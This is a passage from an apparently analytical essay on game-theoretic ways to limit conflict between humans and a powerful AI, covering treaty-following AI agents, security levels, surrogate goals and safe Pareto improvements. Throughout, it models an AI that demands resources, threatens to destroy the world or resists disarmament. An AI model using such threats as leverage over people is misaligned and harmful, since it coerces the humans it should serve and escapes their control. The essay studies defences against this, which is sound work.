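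Someone could still sabotage the successor, and inspecting weights doesn't reveal everything a model will do. But according to the post, verification needn't be perfect, and the lottery example shows how imperfect it can be. Suppose a betrayed power gets nothing. The weaker power expects 30 units from the lottery if the agreement holds and 18 from war. Since 18 is 60% of 30, it prefers the lottery as long as its chance of being betrayed is below 40%. The stronger power's limit is also 40%. In general, the limit equals the fraction of the total that fighting would destroy. Fairly weak verification can therefore be enough when war would be ruinous, but if competition would waste only 2% of the total, rivals must be nearly certain of each other.

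*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a more modest proposal. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty, so the state's promise would be part of how its agents work. The article lists obstacles that treaties on advanced AI would otherwise face. Monitoring could expose military secrets, a leading state might stop sharing benefits despite having promised to share them, and agents might exploit loopholes in the text.

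Treaty-following agents would make it harder to break a treaty by accident or through routine orders. But a state that wanted to cheat could give the forbidden task to human staff or to an agent without the restriction, so its rivals would have to know about every important agent it used. The article also focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later. The automated firms in Critch's story are private, so governments would have to extend the rules to them.

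Enforcement might not arrive in time. *freeing thucydides* concedes that faster change makes promises harder to trust, though it expects higher stakes to add to the pressure to negotiate. But one commenter on the post feared that the prospect of losing would become intolerable before any agreement was ready, and that the situation would end "in fire".

Even a perfectly enforced deal might leave most people with little. The split would reflect the parties' military power when they made the deal, which may not match their shares of resources. In the contest between the human bloc and the AI, the AI had 1% of the resources but would have rejected any deal that gave it less than 9%. *freeing thucydides* warns that if AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

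### Stopping the minority

Christiano suggested that in practice a large majority could stop a minority from doing something bad. But then the groups would have to act together, which strategy-stealing was meant to make unnecessary.

Suppose an AI's strategy would make 99 human groups lose 18 units in total, or about 0.18 each, and stopping it would use up 5 units. A group that supplied all 5 units alone would lose far more than it saved. If 28 groups split the 5 units equally, each would give up slightly less than it saved. With 27 groups, each would give up slightly more. The majority therefore doesn't need complete unity here, but more than a quarter of its members would have to contribute while the rest benefit without contributing.

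Stopping the AI also doesn't prevent people from wasting resources by competing with each other. In the 100-player contest, removing the AI would have barely reduced the independent groups' losses. To preserve most of the total, the majority would also have to restrain its own members, and an authority able to do that raises Carlsmith's worry about tyranny.

The majority would also have to act early. If the AI already has a weapon that can destroy the world, trying to disarm it may set the weapon off, so this is the same kind of gamble as refusing the AI's demands. Before the AI has the weapon, a failed attempt might waste only the resources spent on it.

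### A guaranteed minimum

A different kind of promise would be that people can get at least a certain amount whatever the AI does, even if their share falls. Game theorists call the largest amount a player can guarantee themselves the player's security level. In the 100-unit contest, the united human bloc's security level is 81 units.

This promise also depends on the groups acting together. A single group with one unit can guarantee itself only about 0.0025 units if the other 99 players might all put everything they have into grabbing. The separate guarantees of 99 such groups add up to about 0.25 units.

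The 81 units assume that the AI can reduce the total only by grabbing. If it can also destroy a fraction d of whatever the contest leaves, and people can't prevent this, then

guaranteed amount = 81 × (1 − d)

| Fraction the AI can destroy | Amount people can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81 |
| 10% | 72.9 |
| 50% | 40.5 |
| 90% | 8.1 |
| 100% | 0 |

People can rely on this number without understanding the AI's goals, predicting its strategy or trusting its promises, but they do have to know what its weapons can do. They can also use the formula to judge when defence is worth the resources it uses. Suppose people used 10 units to build shelters and spread out their industry, which reduced d from 50% to 20%. With fewer resources left, they could secure only 72 units before any destruction, but they would be sure of keeping about 58 afterwards, compared with 40.5 without these defences.

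The best objection is that the guarantee disappears in the cases people fear most. If one party has a weapon that can destroy everything, the guarantee is zero however rich people are. The guarantee is also a poor forecast because it assumes the AI will do its worst. An AI that wanted to keep its own resources might never use such a weapon. If there were a 5% chance that it would, people could expect about 77 units, even though they would be guaranteed none. The guarantee is also measured in resources, so people still need to know what those resources will be worth if the oceans are gone.

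### Keeping the demands and changing the fight

Rivals who can't agree on how to divide something may still agree to make their disagreement less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement changes how parties handle a dispute so that each ends up at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the formal theory with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert.

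Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. By default, both countries raise armies, because an unarmed country would be open to invasion. If both demand the desert, they go to war. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict what the commissions will choose.

The parliaments can do better by giving the commissions new instructions. Neither may raise an army, but each must treat a clash of demands as if it were still as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

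| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | What the countries get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have compromised, nothing changes. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they would go to war one time in sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can see that neither country can lose by the change without knowing how likely war is.

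This works only if each parliament makes its instructions depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army. So each parliament instructs its commission to follow the new rules if the other parliament has given matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form an equilibrium, provided that each party does at least as well by default as it could if the other tried to minimize its payoff.

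They also need two assumptions about the commissions: that removing options that are always worse than some alternative doesn't affect their choices, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption can fail if people attach meaning to an option's name or history. For example, a general who would never invade might be willing to make a demand that couldn't lead to war.

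The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. The modern version of single combat is a simulated war whose outcome both sides agree to honor.

The same idea could save the units that the human bloc and the AI use up in the 100-unit contest. In the real contest, the bloc spends 9 units on grabbing and the AI spends 1, which leaves the bloc with 81 and the AI with 9. If they simulated those efforts instead, they could divide all 100 units in the same proportions, so that the bloc got 90 and the AI got 10.

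The agenda's other main example is a surrogate goal, an additional goal that an agent gives its successor so that rivals will threaten it instead of what the agent really cares about. Suppose an AI demands 50 units and threatens to destroy the world, and people's AI gives in half the time. People can expect 25 units. Now suppose their AI is equally likely to give in when the rival threatens to melt a block of metal. Whenever it refuses, the rival melts the block and people keep their 99 units, so they can expect 74.5.

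The rival must still lose about as much as before when a threat fails. If it could melt the block without losing anything, it would make more threats. In this example, melting the block would have to use up practically the rival's whole unit, since it would also have lost that unit by destroying the world. People's AI could give in very slightly more often to the new threat than to the old one, so that the rival would choose the new one.

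### Why a party might refuse

A safe Pareto improvement helps every party once they have all adopted it, but a party may worry about how the others will behave if it agrees. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes three risks: those who join may bargain harder, those who stay out may do the same, and the parties may insist on incompatible improvements.

Participants might bargain harder in a simulated contest because simulated effort uses up no resources. The human bloc could claim that it would have spent all 99 units on grabbing. The AI would then get 1 unit, much less than the 9 it gets from real fighting, so it would refuse to take part. It would join only if the bloc's simulated effort stayed at about 9 units. The agenda calls one version of this condition participation independence, meaning that a party demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart participates.

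A stricter condition may be necessary. A party might demand 60% from participants and non-participants alike, but only because it expects the improvement to soften any conflict. If it had known that the other side would stay out, it would have demanded 50%. Making the same demand of both groups satisfies participation independence, but the higher demand makes real conflict more likely when the other side stays out. Researchers disagree about whether parties also need to rule this out.

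*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each party would choose to participate. In its model, the parties submit computer programs that can read one another's code. Each program makes its usual demands, and if the result is wasteful, the programs move to a better outcome that both have proposed.

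In their example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. The first option is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 1 and 3. A third option is worth 1 to each user. If both assistants insist on their own user's favorite, there is no meeting and both users get nothing. With renegotiation, the assistants can fall back on the third option.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, given certain beliefs about the other side, each party will be willing to renegotiate at least to a minimum, the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each user. This partly solves the problem of incompatible improvements, because the parties don't have to agree on anything fairer. But they may fail to improve on the minimum.

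The minimum can be very low. When two parties divide 100 units, giving everything to the other side is efficient, so each party's minimum is zero. The result then rules out wars and carried-out threats that would leave people with less than zero, but it doesn't guarantee them any of the 100 units. The guarantee is more useful when the parties share some interests, like the two users who both want to meet.

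The result depends partly on what parties believe about those who refuse to renegotiate. If one side offers to renegotiate only with partners who don't take advantage of such offers, others have little reason to take advantage, since they would lose the offer. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that parties may react to crude information, such as whether someone uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does. The model also assumes that the parties commit at the same time, whereas a real AI might gain by committing first, and that each party can check what the other's program would have done in different circumstances.

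It would be hard to prove that a commission, or an AI, really treats a harmless clash as if it were a war, but some of this checking may be avoidable. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that outsiders can verify afterwards by looking at what the parties did. In one example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and each must choose between sending its navy and making a diplomatic announcement. Instead of acting on their choices, they write them down and follow a lottery that depends on both. According to the paper, the lotteries turn an original payoff of v into 0.6v + 2. A country that would have won 5 still expects 5, and a country that would have got 0 expects 2.

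If both countries write down "navy", the rule turns the −10 that each would have suffered in a war into −4. (The paper's table has −5.5, which doesn't fit the rule.) The countries get this −4 through a lottery with an equal chance of war and of joint control. This method can't remove the danger entirely, because the countries' choices must carry real risks for the new game to have the same structure as the old one.

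Early mistakes could rule out safe Pareto improvements. The agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal when it most needed one. AIs might also rush into commitments incompatible with such improvements. The center considers it likely that advanced AIs will use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but not likely enough for researchers to ignore these dangers.

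Oesterheld has also pointed out that the basic argument gives a good reason to prefer a safe Pareto improvement to the default, but not to every other strategy. For example, Aliceland's parliament might do better by ordering its commission always to demand the desert, if Bobbesia would give in. One response is to look for changes that improve on any strategy the parties might have started with, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do.

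### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Unity | Commitment | Destructive technology | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient bargains, perhaps enforced by AI | Nearly every party that could do serious damage must join | Rivals must be able to trust each other's promises | Agreement must come before most of the damage | Wasteful contests, arms races, boiling oceans |
| Stopping the minority | Enough of the majority must pay and act together | Needed within the majority | The majority must act before the minority can retaliate | Reckless or hostile minorities, including locusts |
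| Guaranteed minimum | People must act as one bloc | Needed within the bloc | The guarantee shrinks as d grows | Any rival with limited weapons |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Rivals need a compatible fallback, but not a fair split | Each side must be able to check the other's conditional commitments | They can work against very destructive weapons if adopted early | Incompatible demands and threats |

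Safe Pareto improvements require the least agreement about what is fair, but they also require the most precise commitments. They add little for the oceans, where the owners mostly want the same change and need only an enforceable treaty. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can commit to cooperate if the other makes the same commitment.

Both kinds of bargain fail against a locust that is winning and enjoys the destruction. People would then have to rely on stopping it or on what they could defend. Both options require the human majority to be united but don't require the rival's consent, so they suit a world in which people trust one another more than they trust the AI.

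The repairs can also support one another. A higher guaranteed minimum strengthens people's position in a negotiation, because they needn't accept anything below it. If the AI could credibly threaten to destroy half of the total, it could push people down to 40.5 units. With the shelters, it could push them down only to about 58.

The hardest case is an AI that can already destroy everything. People can't guarantee themselves anything, and trying to disarm the AI might end the world. A surrogate goal would save the world when people refused the AI's demand, but they would still lose 50 units whenever they gave in.
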